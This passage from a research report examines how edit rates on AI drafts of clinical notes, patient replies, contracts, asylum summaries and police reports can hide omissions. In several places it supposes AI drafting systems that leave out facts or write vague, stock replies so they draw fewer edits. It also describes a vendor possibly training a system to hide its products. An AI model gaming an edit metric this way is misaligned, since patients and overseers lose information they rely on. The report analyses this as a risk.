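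A further check of 40 rejected omissions gives a better idea of what the strict standard excluded:

| Reason for rejecting the omission | Number of 40 |
|---|---|
| Not important enough | 17 |
| Not required in this kind of note | 9 |
| Stated elsewhere in the note | 10 |
| Wrongly rejected | 3 |
| Never said in the visit | 1 |

An auditor who expected each fact in a particular section would have counted the ten that appeared elsewhere. An auditor who wanted a fuller note might have counted many of the first 26 too.

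To measure the effect of strictness, the researchers had one model review 1,295 of the possible errors again. When told to refute an error if it reasonably could, the model upheld 9.3%. When told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, it upheld 79.0%. The share of notes with at least one error rose from 28% to 97%.

Strictness had much less effect on the mix of errors. Omissions made up 22% to 34% of upheld errors, depending on the reviewer and the instructions, and would have made up only 31% if every possible error had been accepted. Lenient review alone therefore can't explain the gap between 23% and the 54% to 86% that other audits report. The rest of the gap must come from how auditors search, what they count as an omission, or the scribes themselves. The scribes do matter, since Biro's two products differed by 29 percentage points under the same reviewers.

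The test conditions also added errors of commission, because none of the three scribes had access to a patient record and they often made up a name, sex or date that the recording didn't provide. These made-up details account for 137 of the 618 errors. Without them, omissions would be about 30% of the total.

The studies disagree much less when they are compared by the share of notes with an omission instead of the share of errors that are omissions. *One note in three* finds at least one omission in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% at Davis. The methods differ so much that the match could be partly a coincidence, but a hospital comparing scribes should still prefer the share of notes to the share of errors.

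A total error count can favor a scribe that leaves things out. Scribe A had 0.45 verified errors per note, compared with 1.53 and 1.94 for the other two scribes. But in 53 of its 128 errors, the note omitted the likely diagnosis that the doctor had told the patient. The other two made no errors of this kind. Scribe A also received written transcripts while the others worked from audio, so their error rates aren't directly comparable. Shorter notes don't always contain fewer errors. Among five products tested on simulated visits, one wrote significantly shorter notes than three of the others and had the highest proportion of errors.

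Overall ratings can hide omissions too. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* reports omissions in notes from all six products it covers, but rates the notes from three as excellent and those from the other three as good.

### One missing symptom in later records

If the doctor in the knee visit signs the draft that omits the black stool, the note will include the instruction to stop ibuprofen but not the reason. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, warn that a later clinician may follow such a plan without knowing why. A later clinician might also reverse the plan and prescribe ibuprofen again if the knee still hurts after a month, because the note gives no reason to avoid it.

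The gap can spread to other documents. If the doctor refers the patient to an orthopedic surgeon and bases the letter on the note, the surgeon reads only about the knee. Billing staff who code the visit from the note have no reason to enter a code for melena (black stool). A researcher who later uses those codes to look for possible bleeding among people taking ibuprofen will miss this patient.

An AI system may then summarize the chart before the next visit. According to slides published by the National Academies, such a summary can present an error in an earlier note as confirmed history. If the earlier note omitted digestive symptoms, the summary might state that the chart contains none, and a hurried reader could conclude that the patient denied having any.

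By this stage the omission is also harder to detect. The new summary is based on the chart, which doesn't mention the stool. A reviewer who carefully compares the two will find the summary complete and make no edits. Only the recording of the first visit, the doctor's memory or the patient could supply the missing fact.

The doctor might still recover it if the patient mentions the stool again, or if the blood count shows anemia and leads the doctor to ask about bleeding. Nobody knows how often doctors recover facts that scribes leave out. Sorin and Klang offer an argument but no data, and call for studies that follow errors from the visit through later notes, referrals, orders and AI summaries. Medical Economics describes a review by researchers at the University of Edinburgh that warns of missed symptoms and medications, but the review's analysis of risks also rests mainly on editorials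 and opinion pieces.

*Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use*, the closest evidence on later care, compares visits with an AI scribe, a human scribe or no scribe. The AI-scribed notes contained more psychiatric symptoms, so an AI scribe doesn't necessarily omit more than a clinician would. But fewer of those visits led to a depression diagnosis, an antidepressant prescription or a mental health referral. Psychiatric News' *AI Scribes Note More Psychiatric Symptoms, Lead to Less Diagnosis, Treatment* puts the figures at 14% with an AI scribe and 17% without one.

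Differences between the patients could explain this result, and it isn't evidence that the scribes changed anyone's treatment. But it does show that a symptom can be recorded in the note without leading to action. A study of omissions would therefore have to check both whether a fact was missing and whether later clinicians would have used it.

### Whether tracking edits has made scribes terser

No known study shows that an AI scribe became terser because a vendor or hospital tracked edits. The studies of edits at Davis and Irvine describe how clinicians changed drafts, and were not designed to test whether the drafts changed in response.

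The nearest evidence points to longer drafts, not shorter ones. When Jeong and colleagues trained models on edited hospital summaries, the models wrote longer summaries, although the edits came from a simulated reviewer that restored every omission. The Edinburgh review also found that scribes write longer notes than clinicians do. Neither finding rules out omissions that lower edit rates, because a long note can still leave out the one uncertain detail.

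A direct test would run the same recorded visits through successive versions of a scribe and measure the notes' length and how many of the needed facts they include. The researchers would also need to know whether the vendor had used edits to train or choose each new version. If drafts lost needed facts only after the vendor began using edits, while a similar scribe developed without edit data kept them, that would be good evidence that using edits caused the loss.

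Irvine has pairs of drafts and final notes going back to December 2023, so researchers there could check whether drafts became shorter over time. They would need recordings or transcripts to tell whether the shorter drafts had lost anything important. Outside auditors may not even know which version of a scribe wrote a note. The notes in *One note in three* date from June and August 2026, and the researchers could not get a version number for any of the three scribes, so they could not tell whether a product had changed in between.

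## Edits to AI-drafted replies to patients

Doctors have to produce a note for every visit, so they must fix or replace a bad draft. But they can ignore a drafted reply to a patient's message and start a blank one, or not answer at all. Errors in a drafted reply are also easier to check, because the patient's message is on the same screen. But a good reply often needs something that isn't in the message, such as a question about another symptom or a warning about one the patient doesn't have yet.

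### How often clinicians use the drafts

Two early trials, in San Diego and Colorado, found limited use and no clear time savings. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) compared 52 physicians at UC San Diego who received drafts with 70 colleagues who did not. About half of the 52 started receiving drafts three weeks later than the rest. With drafts, physicians spent 21.8% longer reading before they began a reply, and their replies were 17.9% longer. Their writing time did not change significantly.

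*Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages* (English, Laughlin and colleagues, 2024) reports that staff at nine Colorado clinics used 2,596 of 21,323 drafts, or 12%. Only 5 of the 43 physicians and advanced practice clinicians who answered a survey agreed that "significant edits are rarely needed".

Later results are higher but vary a lot. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) follows 75 health professionals in New York from October 2023 to August 2024. They used 19.4% of drafts overall, and the rate rose from 12% to 20% as the hospital refined its prompts. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (2025), Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues found that 100 physicians in a Dutch hospital started from the draft in 58% of 919 replies.

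The percentages aren't directly comparable because the Dutch figure is a share of replies sent, while the Colorado figure is a share of all drafts, including any for messages that nobody answered. In New York, 80% of the messages with drafts received no reply. A hospital with that reply rate can't use more than 20% of its drafts, however good they are.

Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues measured how closely Dutch replies matched their AI drafts with two standard scores for shared words, ROUGE-1 and BLEU-1. Of the 529 replies that began with a draft, only 227 passed the cutoff of a 10% word match. Those 227 made up about a quarter of all replies, including those typed from scratch. Their median ROUGE-1 score was 0.86, which the researchers interpret as physicians keeping 86% of the draft. Replies typed from scratch scored 0.16.

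The cutoff may overstate how much draft text the other physicians discarded, because the replies below it still had a median ROUGE-1 score of 0.58. Neither score can detect content missing from both the draft and the sent reply, and an edit count can't either.

### What hospitals change in their prompts

NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* credits better prompting for the New York drafts' growing popularity but doesn't describe how the prompts changed, so it's unclear whether shorter drafts or a warmer tone contributed.

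The researchers found that the drafts staff used tended to be shorter, more readable and more informative than the ones they passed over. Physicians preferred concise, neutral text, while support staff liked a warmer tone. This gives some support to the idea that brevity makes staff more likely to use a draft, but it is only a correlation. A simple question may lead to a short draft and also be easy to answer. Shortening a draft by leaving out what the patient needs to know would also make it less informative.

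Much of the work of using an AI draft is reading it. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports researchers' estimate that reviewing a draft adds 135% to the time it takes to read the patient's message alone. Doctors therefore have good reason to want short drafts, even if they need just as many edits.

Colorado's changes show that a draft can be both short and specific. The clinics told the model to be concise, but also gave it the assessment and plan from the clinician's last note. When a patient wrote that her hot flashes had subsided, the draft encouraged her to continue the plant-based diet that the clinician had suggested in that note.

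Emory Healthcare in Atlanta has published more detail about its prompts. Snider (2026), in *Less Typing and Forwarding, More Caring*, lists several changes that Emory made after it moved to the model GPT-5.1 in April 2026. New instructions told the model to:

- keep its response minimal
- answer without summarizing the patient's message
- not ask for more information or suggest follow-up unless told to
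- not add precautionary advice about urgent or emergency care unless told to

Emory's stated problem was wordy drafts that anticipated worsening symptoms, and Snider doesn't mention edit rates. But the last two instructions remove the same kinds of content that models left out after researchers fine-tuned them on clinicians' past replies. A hospital that asks only for less clutter can therefore also get drafts with fewer questions and warnings.

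Whether this is a risk depends on what else the hospital does. Emory's policy is to phone patients whose symptoms need investigation. If staff can't reach a patient, the policy is to send a brief message asking the patient to call back or take appropriate emergency action. A nurse who follows the policy can ask the questions and give the warning by phone.

### Longer than clinicians' own replies

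Most of today's AI drafts aren't short, so templated brevity doesn't explain how clinicians edit them. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and concludes that drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies and nearly always needed edits. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes one comparison in which drafts were about three times as long as clinicians' replies. *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients' In-Basket Messages* (Small, Wiesenfeld and colleagues, 2024) also found that AI replies used more complex language and were harder to read.

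This is good evidence that brevity isn't the main pattern so far. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if developers trained models on edits, because many of these hospitals used a general model, GPT-4, with their own prompts. When a draft is longer than the reply a clinician wants to send, much of the editing is likely to be cutting. In one example from San Diego, the physician cut a 103-word draft to 59 words and kept only one sentence of small talk about the patient's knee. A model trained to avoid such edits would probably write shorter drafts, which might be an improvement at first.

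A long draft can also leave out what matters. Hu and colleagues note that in a test with simulated messages from cancer patients, the AI replies were longer than the doctors' but contained less direct action and more education. For example, a patient who asks whether to stop a drug may get three sentences on side effects but no answer.

Some drafts are also too short. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) lists 59 types of error in drafts at Stanford, and "Message Too Short" was among the ten that the researchers' automated checker flagged most often. But the checker isn't very reliable, since even its better version matched a physician's exact set of error labels for only half of 100 drafts. The physician found errors in 57 of those drafts, nearly all of which involved clinical reasoning. That figure doesn't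 represent drafts in general, because the researchers deliberately included many that the checker had flagged.

### Which communication goals the drafts met

Lee, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Use of a Medical Communication Framework to Assess the Quality*, directly checked whether drafts answer the patient, which length and use don't show. Two primary care physicians judged 201 drafts from a trial at Ohio State University against five goals that medical schools teach for conversations with patients. They could mark a draft as doing both well and badly on the same goal.

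| Goal | Drafts with a strength | Drafts with a shortcoming |
|---|---|---|
| Building rapport | 87 | 35 |
| Setting out next steps | 73 | 39 |
| Gathering information | 43 | 60 |
| Giving information | 43 | 89 |
| Responding to emotion | 9 | 17 |

The drafts did best at expressing respect and outlining common next steps, which often need only stock phrases. They did worse when the reply depended on the particular patient. For 58 of the 89 drafts with a shortcoming in the information they gave, at least one reviewer judged that the draft did not address what the patient needed to know. For example, one patient asked about donating a kidney, and the draft gave information about donating blood.

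On average, the reviewers would still have used 56.5% of the drafts for general messages as a starting point, and 45.2% of those for clerical ones, such as requests for paperwork, even though about 73% of all drafts had at least one shortcoming. They expected to make major edits to an average of 45% of the general drafts they would use, but the figure was 26% for one reviewer and 65% for the other. Lee and colleagues conclude that whether a draft is used is a poor guide to its quality.

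The study's drafts came from GPT-3.5, which is now very old and saw little of the patients' charts. The reviewers didn't see the charts. They also scored a goal only where a draft touched on it, so the table probably undercounts missing content, such as a warning about when to seek urgent care. The physicians who completed the trial voted unanimously against adopting the tool, partly because reviewing drafts added to their mental work.

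### "Please schedule an appointment"

A stock deferral puts off the patient's question with a phrase that would fit almost any message. In survey comments, some physicians in San Diego complained about such deferrals, describing the drafts as too focused on recommending appointments.

In one of their examples, a patient wrote that the pharmacy had a 1.75 mg dose of a weight-loss drug in stock. The draft offered to prescribe it, then recommended an appointment to discuss the change. The physician kept the draft's pleasantries but replaced this passage with a concern that the dose was fairly high and couldn't be split, and asked what the patient thought about the risk of side effects. Deferring the discussion to an appointment didn't save any editing here because the physician had something specific to say.

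Stock deferrals can result directly from prompt instructions. Emory's original prompts included the line "Simply respond with a request that the patient schedule an appointment." Another line instructed the model to do the same whenever it determined that the patient should contact a clinician. Emory removed both lines before its drafts went live in 2024.

In their place, the hospital told the model to respond very briefly to questions about symptoms or diagnoses and add "\*\*\*", a marker for the clinician to fill in. Like the "[confirm]" marker in a clinical note, "\*\*\*" guarantees an edit. But a model can overuse it. An earlier model, GPT-4o, sometimes produced drafts that consisted only of "\*\*\*".

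### One message and three replies

Suppose a patient takes lisinopril, a drug that lowers blood pressure. On Monday the doctor doubled the dose from 10 mg to 20 mg. On Thursday the patient writes:

> I've felt dizzy when I stand up since you doubled my lisinopril. Should I keep taking it?

The doctor would like the patient to go back to 10 mg. The drafting system could write a specific reply, which in this case gets the old dose wrong:

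> The higher dose may be lowering your blood pressure too much. Go back to 5 mg tomorrow and send me a blood pressure reading today. Call 911 if you faint or have chest pain.

It could hedge:

> Dizziness can have many causes, and a change in medication may sometimes play a role. Please monitor your symptoms and let us know if you have any concerns.

Or it could use a stock deferral:

> Thank you for your message. Please schedule an appointment so we can discuss your symptoms.

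The table compares a doctor who corrects only errors with one who also adds the missing instructions and warning (the last two sentences of the specific reply).

| Draft | Word edits if the doctor only corrects errors | Word edits if the doctor also adds what is missing | What the patient learns if the doctor only corrects errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | 1 | 1 | The likely cause, which dose to take, and when to call 911 |
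| Hedged | 0 | 23 | The drug might be involved |
| Stock | 0 | 23 | An appointment is needed |

Even with its error, the specific draft usually leads to fewer word edits. If the doctor always corrects the dose, the stock reply averages fewer edits only when doctors complete it less than one time in 23 (about 4%). But if the hospital measures the share of drafts sent unchanged, the specific draft counts as edited because of a single digit, while the other two count as unchanged whenever a doctor in a hurry sends them as they are.

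The specific draft is also the only one that can give the patient a wrong dose, and physicians in the experiment with planted errors often sent flawed drafts unedited. A hospital might reasonably prefer a draft that leaves the dose to the doctor. That preference doesn't justify omitting the advice about fainting and chest pain, which doesn't depend on the dose.

### Whether clinicians leave vague replies alone

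A hedged reply avoids edits only if the doctor accepts it, and there is some evidence that doctors don't. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians at the Mayo Clinic rated three AI replies to each of 51 messages without knowing which system wrote each reply. One reply came from Epic's built-in tool, and the others came from two systems that the hospital runs itself, which search more of the patient's records.

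| System | Overall quality (1 to 5) | Expected editing (1 = none, 4 = major) |
|---|---|---|
| Epic's tool | 2.95 | 2.38 |
| Hospital system with GPT-4.1 | 4.27 | 1.46 |
| Hospital system with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.39 | 1.41 |

Clinicians expected to make no edits to about 70% of the hospital systems' replies but only 28% of Epic's. Some commented that Epic's replies offered reassurance without answering the question. The researchers looked at several of these replies and found that they often gave general information or "circled around" an uncertain question. They suggest that this may be a cautious way to avoid unsupported advice, but that it can lead to more editing.

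This is the most direct evidence against the idea that hedging lowers edit rates for patient messages. It isn't conclusive, because the systems differed in much more than vagueness, including the records they could use. The clinicians also estimated their edits instead of making them. They rated three replies to the same message, so they could see from a detailed reply what a vague one lacked, while a doctor working through an inbox sees only one draft per message.

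The researchers also picked messages that required clinical judgment, where a vague answer is especially unhelpful. Epic's completeness scores fell as messages got harder, while the hospital systems' scores barely changed.

One reply from the Gemini system wrongly told a patient to fast before a prostate-specific antigen (PSA) test, and another mentioned a medication that wasn't in the chart. Cao and colleagues did not check every reply for errors, so some that seemed to need no editing may have needed it.

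### Warnings that patients don't know are missing

The dizzy patient can see that the stock reply doesn't answer the question about the pills, and may write again. But the patient lacks the medical knowledge to notice that the reply should also have mentioned fainting or chest pain. A reply with no warning looks the same whether the doctor saw no danger or forgot to include a warning. The patient may even take the request to schedule an appointment as a sign that the problem can wait until the next free slot.

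Patients are therefore unlikely to report this kind of omission, and satisfaction surveys won't reliably reveal it. In one study that Hu and colleagues summarize, laypeople's satisfaction with replies didn't necessarily match clinicians' ratings of the information in them. Hospitals often track measures other than patient satisfaction. WashU IT, describing the use of Epic's drafts at Washington University and BJC HealthCare in St. Louis, reports two figures that wouldn't change if the replies stopped including warnings: staff answer about 95% of messages within half a day, and about 70% of clinicians are satisfied with the tool.

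That leaves the reviewing clinician to restore a missing warning, and clinicians disagree about when a reply needs one. When Seegmiller and colleagues used one clinician's replies as drafts for another, the match on contingency plans scored only 0.06 out of 1. Whether someone restores the warning may therefore depend largely on which clinician opens the message.

Adding a warning to every reply isn't a good solution either. A patient who asks for a refill doesn't need to be told to call 911 for chest pain, and patients may learn to skip such warnings. In a milder case at the Colorado clinics, a patient described an unusual discharge from the nose, and the draft raised the possibility of leaking spinal fluid and urged an appointment as soon as possible. The researchers thought that reply might suit a neurosurgery clinic, but not the clinic that received the message.

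### When a deferral is right

Sometimes a doctor can't answer a patient's question by message, and a draft that defers is better than one that sounds more helpful. In San Diego, a draft reply to a patient with elbow pain suggested that an X-ray or physical therapy might be necessary. The physician instead replied that X-rays were unlikely to show much without a recent injury and that an examination should come first. At Ohio State, a draft agreed to a patient's request for a specific blood test when the doctor needed to know more before ordering anything.

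Hospitals may also have legal reasons to keep drafts cautious. To comply with European rules on medical devices, the Dutch hospital told its model not to give any medical advice. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues think this may have made the drafts less useful, since most patients' questions are likely to be medical.

But a deferral can still be specific about how soon the patient needs help and what to do if the symptoms get worse. For the dizzy patient, it could read:

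> Please call us today so we can check your blood pressure and your dose. Call 911 if you faint or have chest pain.

This reply is eight words longer than the stock deferral. It doesn't guess at the cause or name a dose, so it gives the doctor little to correct. If the doctor sends it as written, its edit count is zero, the same as the stock deferral's.

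## Missing clauses and vague wording in AI-drafted legal documents

Hospitals have published edit rates for AI drafts and counts of what the drafts leave out, though rarely for the same notes. There is less evidence on legal documents, and no known study reports both how much lawyers, police officers or officials change AI drafts and what those drafts omit. The argument that omissions lower edit rates in law is therefore based mostly on reasoning and on how the drafting tools work.

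### A vague deadline and a missing cap

Suppose a small software firm and its customer agree by email that the firm will deliver by March 1, 2027, and will owe at most $200,000 if something goes wrong. The firm's lawyer gives the email to an AI system and asks for a contract. A draft that followed the email would include:

> The Supplier shall deliver the software by March 1, 2027. The Supplier's total liability under this agreement shall not exceed $200,000.

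The system instead writes:

> The Supplier shall use reasonable efforts to deliver the software promptly.

The deadline in this draft is vague, and the liability cap is missing. Restoring a firm deadline takes 8 word edits (four deletions, one substitution and three insertions), and adding the cap takes 11.

The system could also have stated both terms with the wrong month and amount, or used placeholders, writing "by [INSERT delivery date]" and "shall not exceed [INSERT amount]".

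| Draft | Word edits if the lawyer only reads the draft | Word edits if the lawyer checks it against the email |
|---|---|---|
| Vague deadline, no cap | 0 | 19 |
| Wrong month and wrong amount | 0 | 2 |
| Placeholders for both terms | 5 | 5 |

The placeholders require five edits either way, because the lawyer has to look up the terms to fill them in. If the lawyer always restores both terms or neither, the vague draft gets fewer edits on average as long as they are restored in less than about 26% of contracts (5/19). If the firm measures the share of drafts changed at all, the placeholder draft counts as changed every time, so the draft most likely to lead to a correct contract looks the worst.

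Restoring both terms may barely change the retained percentage if the rest of the contract is long. In a signed contract of 2,000 words, it lowers the percentage only from 100% to about 99%.

### Boilerplate and bargaining

Most of those 2,000 words are boilerplate, or standard clauses on matters such as notices and which country's law applies. Lawyers usually want this stock wording because courts and other lawyers already know what it means, whereas a stock phrase in a clinical note, such as "Medications reviewed", often replaces something the next doctor needs. The retained percentage can therefore be very high both for a good contract draft and for one that lacks a liability cap.

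Vagueness can also be deliberate. The software firm might prefer "reasonable efforts", which would make a late delivery easier to defend. If its lawyer replaced a correct deadline with that phrase to reopen the bargaining, the edit count would rise by eight even though the draft had followed the instructions. micro1, one of the makers of a benchmark for contract negotiation, describes a redline (a lawyer's marked change) as a move in a negotiation. The redline may show what the lawyer changed but not why, so the benchmark turns the most important judgments into explicit scoring criteria.

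Contracts have a second reader with opposing interests, a protection that clinical notes lack. The customer's lawyer has good reason to restore the deadline but no reason to add a cap that protects the software firm, so the other side is least likely to fix the omission that hurts the firm most. Even if the other side restores a term, the firm's edit count may not include the change, because the firm's own lawyer has already approved the draft.

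A missing term can go unnoticed for years. The missing cap matters only if the software is late or doesn't work. If it fails in 2030 and the customer loses $3 million, the firm discovers the gap long after the draft was counted as a success. A court might fill some gaps, for example by requiring delivery within a reasonable time, but it is unlikely to add a $200,000 cap. The law firm Harris Sliwoski warns that countries also differ in how they treat terms a contract leaves out, and advises clients to write down anything that matters.

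Its experience suggests that brevity isn't the usual problem with AI contracts today. One of its lawyers has read well over a hundred contracts drafted or heavily revised with AI in the past year, and says a five-page deal can grow to 35 pages after a few prompts. AI systems add provisions when asked what is missing or how to make a contract safer. This is one lawyer's impression, and it concerns people who asked for more text, not systems trained to reduce edits. Even a 35-page contract can omit a term the parties agreed on.

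### Tests of contract drafts

The closest evidence on contracts compares the quality of drafts and doesn't measure editing. Artificial Lawyer's *AI Tools Sometimes Better Than Human Lawyers* (2025) describes a benchmark that scored AI tools and experienced lawyers on reliability and usefulness, and the AI platforms on how well they supported the work. The lawyers produced reliable drafts in 56.7% of tasks, and several AI tools matched or beat them. Ambrogi (2025) concludes that routine, low-risk contracts may be the best candidates for AI drafting. The tools tested are now more than a year old, so the results probably understate what current tools can do.

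Edit rates compare an AI draft with the contract lawyers sign after editing it. If experienced lawyers often write unreliable drafts themselves, that contract is not a dependable standard for what the AI draft should have said.

Canadian Lawyer's *Analysis of over 3,000 contracts finds 60 percent had drafting errors* describes a larger study of signed contracts, in which Spellbook, a legal AI company, examined agreements that companies had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. In one loan agreement, the amount in words and the amount in figures differed by $190,000. According to Spellbook's *Humans Hallucinate Too*, the company counted only mistakes it could prove from the document itself, so it describes its numbers as a minimum. This method can detect conflicting amounts but not the omission of a cap that the parties agreed on by email.

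### Summaries of asylum interviews

The UK Home Office checked AI output for missing information, but the officials who used it weren't editing drafts. The tool summarizes transcripts of asylum interviews, which can exceed 50 pages, to help decision-makers get to know a case. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two eight-week pilots in 2024. The first had 60 decision-makers with the tool and 15 without it, and the second had 45 with it and 15 without. Across both pilots, decision-makers logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it.

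Technical specialists reviewed all the summaries before decision-makers saw them, and removed 9% for being inaccurate or missing information. The Home Office doesn't say how many had omissions. Because decision-makers never saw the removed summaries, the pilots can't show whether they would have noticed the omissions.

Decision-makers with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%, and a sample of their decisions was similar in quality to the comparison group's. But only 42% of the 26 people who answered the survey after the first pilot felt the summaries gave the right amount of information. Some also complained that the summaries didn't show where in the transcript to find each point, which makes statements slower to check.

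Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* reports that the Home Office fully rolled out the tool in April 2026, and warns that summaries can leave out facts relevant to a claim. A parliamentary question that month asked how the department prevents caseworkers from receiving incomplete summaries. The minister's written answer, *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), says that decision-makers must read all the evidence in each case. Close reading would catch omissions, but the tool saves time by letting decision-makers go through the transcript faster.

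### Placeholders in police reports

Draft One, a tool from the body camera and Taser maker Axon, is the clearest example of software that deliberately makes reviewers edit. It writes a police report from the audio of an officer's body camera. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the draft contains an "INSERT" statement wherever the transcript lacks information the report needs, and the officer has to edit each one before moving on. Axon's researchers intended this partly to stop officers from trusting the draft too much. At the time, 326 police agencies were piloting the system.

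Axon has published a sample draft about a driver stopped for speeding in a school zone. It has seven placeholders, including one for how the officer determined the speed and one for why the driver got a warning instead of a citation. Without the speed placeholder, the draft would have read smoothly but omitted any radar reading, which a defense lawyer might later ask about. Because of the placeholders, even an officer who agrees with every sentence has to make at least seven edits.

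A placeholder makes a gap visible but doesn't guarantee that the officer fills it. The digital rights group EFF pointed out in 2025 that officers can quickly delete placeholders. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), the software blocks a report that still contains a placeholder, so an officer can get past the check by deleting the text.

Placeholders also can't mark gaps the system doesn't detect. If the transcription drops a witness's statement that the driver was on the phone, nothing in the transcript shows that it is missing. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) argues that officers are unlikely to fix transcription mistakes, because they won't remember the whole conversation and comparing the text with the audio takes a long time. Its example is a tool that police in Hertfordshire, England, tried and then stopped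 using to transcribe victims' calls and statements.

### Required edits and deliberate errors

Police agencies can also set Draft One to require a minimum amount of editing, from 10% to 40% of the words. Replacing a placeholder with new text counts toward the minimum but deleting it doesn't, which sensibly encourages officers to fill gaps. Deleting or moving other words does count, so an officer could meet the 10% minimum on a 400-word draft by cutting about 40 words of true detail. A police agency with this setting therefore can't use its edit rate to judge the drafts.

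Another optional setting adds absurd sentences that the officer must remove, such as one about a spy network of highly trained squirrels. This tests whether the officer reads the draft but not whether they remember what happened, because anyone can see that such a sentence doesn't belong. Some real errors are just as obvious. Techdirt's *Report Says AI That Hallucinated A Cop Into A Frog* (2026) covers a case in Utah in which an AI system wrote that a police officer had turned into a frog. An officer can delete errors like these and still overlook an omission, such as a missing witness.

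A recent addition to Draft One could reduce edits without leaving anything out. Before writing the draft, the software analyzes the transcript and prompts the officer for further details, which the officer can type or dictate. Axon tells officers this will save time because the draft will need fewer revisions. If the officer enters "radar, 41 mph", the draft can include the reading instead of a placeholder. The edit rate falls because the officer did some of the work earlier, so an agency comparing versions of the tool should count that work too.

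### Completeness scores and edit data from Axon

Axon's *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives* is the closest evidence on whether finished police reports are complete. Twenty-four outside experts rated 59 reports that officers wrote alone and 59 that officers edited from Draft One's drafts. Two experts rated each report, and they weren't told which kind it was.

| Result for completeness | Officer alone | Officer with Draft One |
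|---|---|---|
| Average rating (1 to 5) | 3.73 | 3.83 |
| Ratings of 3 or below | 38 of 118 (32%) | 42 of 118 (36%) |

On Axon's scale, a 3 means the report lacks three or four elements, and lower scores mean more gaps. Reports written with Draft One had a slightly higher average score but also slightly more scores of 3 or below. Both differences are small, so the study gives little reason to think the tool makes finished reports more or less complete.

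It also isn't a strong test for omissions, because Axon doesn't say whether the experts saw the camera footage. An expert who reads only the report can notice that it never explains how the officer measured the speed, but not that it leaves out a witness. The scores also include whatever the officers added, so they don't show how complete the drafts were.

Evidence on whether AI drafting saves time is mixed. Officers told Axon that Draft One saved them about 22 minutes per report. *AI is writing police reports* (Fradella and White, 2026) cites studies in which AI drafting saved no time and introduced errors even when officers reviewed the drafts.

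Axon is well placed to learn more because it compares drafts with the reports officers submit. Axon's *FAQ* (2025) says that a language model summarizes the edits and sorts officers' additions into groups such as physical evidence, witness statements and legal details. The *FAQ* gives no results, and they wouldn't cover facts that officers overlook.

Axon also plans to use edits to change future drafts. Its *Detailed Description of Use Case* describes a system meant to reduce manual edits by learning an agency's style and formatting preferences from pairs of drafts and final reports. The system keeps only rules that appear in more than 60% of the pairs, so one officer's habit of deleting witness statements won't affect everyone's drafts. But the system also learns nothing when an officer adds a detail nobody said aloud, such as the presence of a knife, because that addition is specific to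 one case.

The riskier possibility is that most officers in an agency delete the same placeholder and a rule to stop including it passes the 60% filter. Axon says the rules cover only style and formatting, so this depends on whether the system treats a placeholder as style or content.

Vendors may also have reasons unrelated to edit rates for omitting facts. Stanley (2026), in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, writes for the American Civil Liberties Union that companies could train their systems to leave their own products out of reports. Vigilant, a maker of license plate scanners, once advised police in a training slideshow to leave the scanners out of reports if they could. Motorola Solutions later bought Vigilant and now sells an AI report tool. Stanley doubts that any vendor trains its system this way yet. If one did, its edit rate probably wouldn't show it, because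 officers who follow advice like Vigilant's have no reason to add the scanner back.

### Laws on keeping the first draft

Nobody can count the edits to a report once the original draft is gone. Axon's Draft One initially deleted the draft when the officer closed the window. EFF quotes an Axon product manager as saying that the company didn't store the draft "by design", to avoid creating "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors.

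California Penal Code section 13663 now requires police agencies to keep the first AI draft of a report for as long as they keep the official report. EFF explains that this lets judges and defense lawyers see which parts the officer wrote and which came from the software. Axon has since added an option to keep original drafts, though it is off by default.

CNA's *Navigating the Artificial Intelligence Governance Landscape* (2026) finds that California's law focuses on the integrity of police reports as evidence, while laws in Texas, Colorado and Utah focus on transparency, discrimination and disclosure. Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires a disclaimer on AI-drafted reports and the author's certification, but doesn't require agencies to keep the draft. An early version of a later bill, Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence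 Amendments* (2026), would have made agencies publish whether they use settings such as a minimum level of human editing. The summary of the next version, two weeks later, doesn't mention those settings.

An auditor also needs the recording to find facts missing from both the draft and the signed report. California requires a record of which video and audio the software used, but this section of the law doesn't say how long the police must keep the footage itself.

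Asking officers for details before drafting also makes reports harder to audit. Draft One works the officer's typed or dictated details into the draft but doesn't store them separately. California defines the first draft as text "produced solely by artificial intelligence", but a radar reading in it may have come from the officer. An auditor comparing that draft with the final report would wrongly conclude that the software had found the reading in the recording.

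## Measures that can detect omissions

Measuring omissions requires a list of the facts the document should contain. The list must come from the source record, because one drawn from the draft or the signed document would lack any fact missing from both. Edit-F1, the score for drafted replies to patients, has a milder form of this problem because its list contains only what one clinician chose to write.

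Even reference notes written by clinicians can be poor lists of what a draft should include. Fox and colleagues compared 98 of them, from two public collections of consultations, with the transcripts. Every note had at least one important discrepancy, with an average of 10.7 per note in the first collection and 7.1 in the second. Most discrepancies in the first collection were missing facts. Some notes also stated a suspicion as a certainty, as when "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis.

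### Missing lines in poems and code

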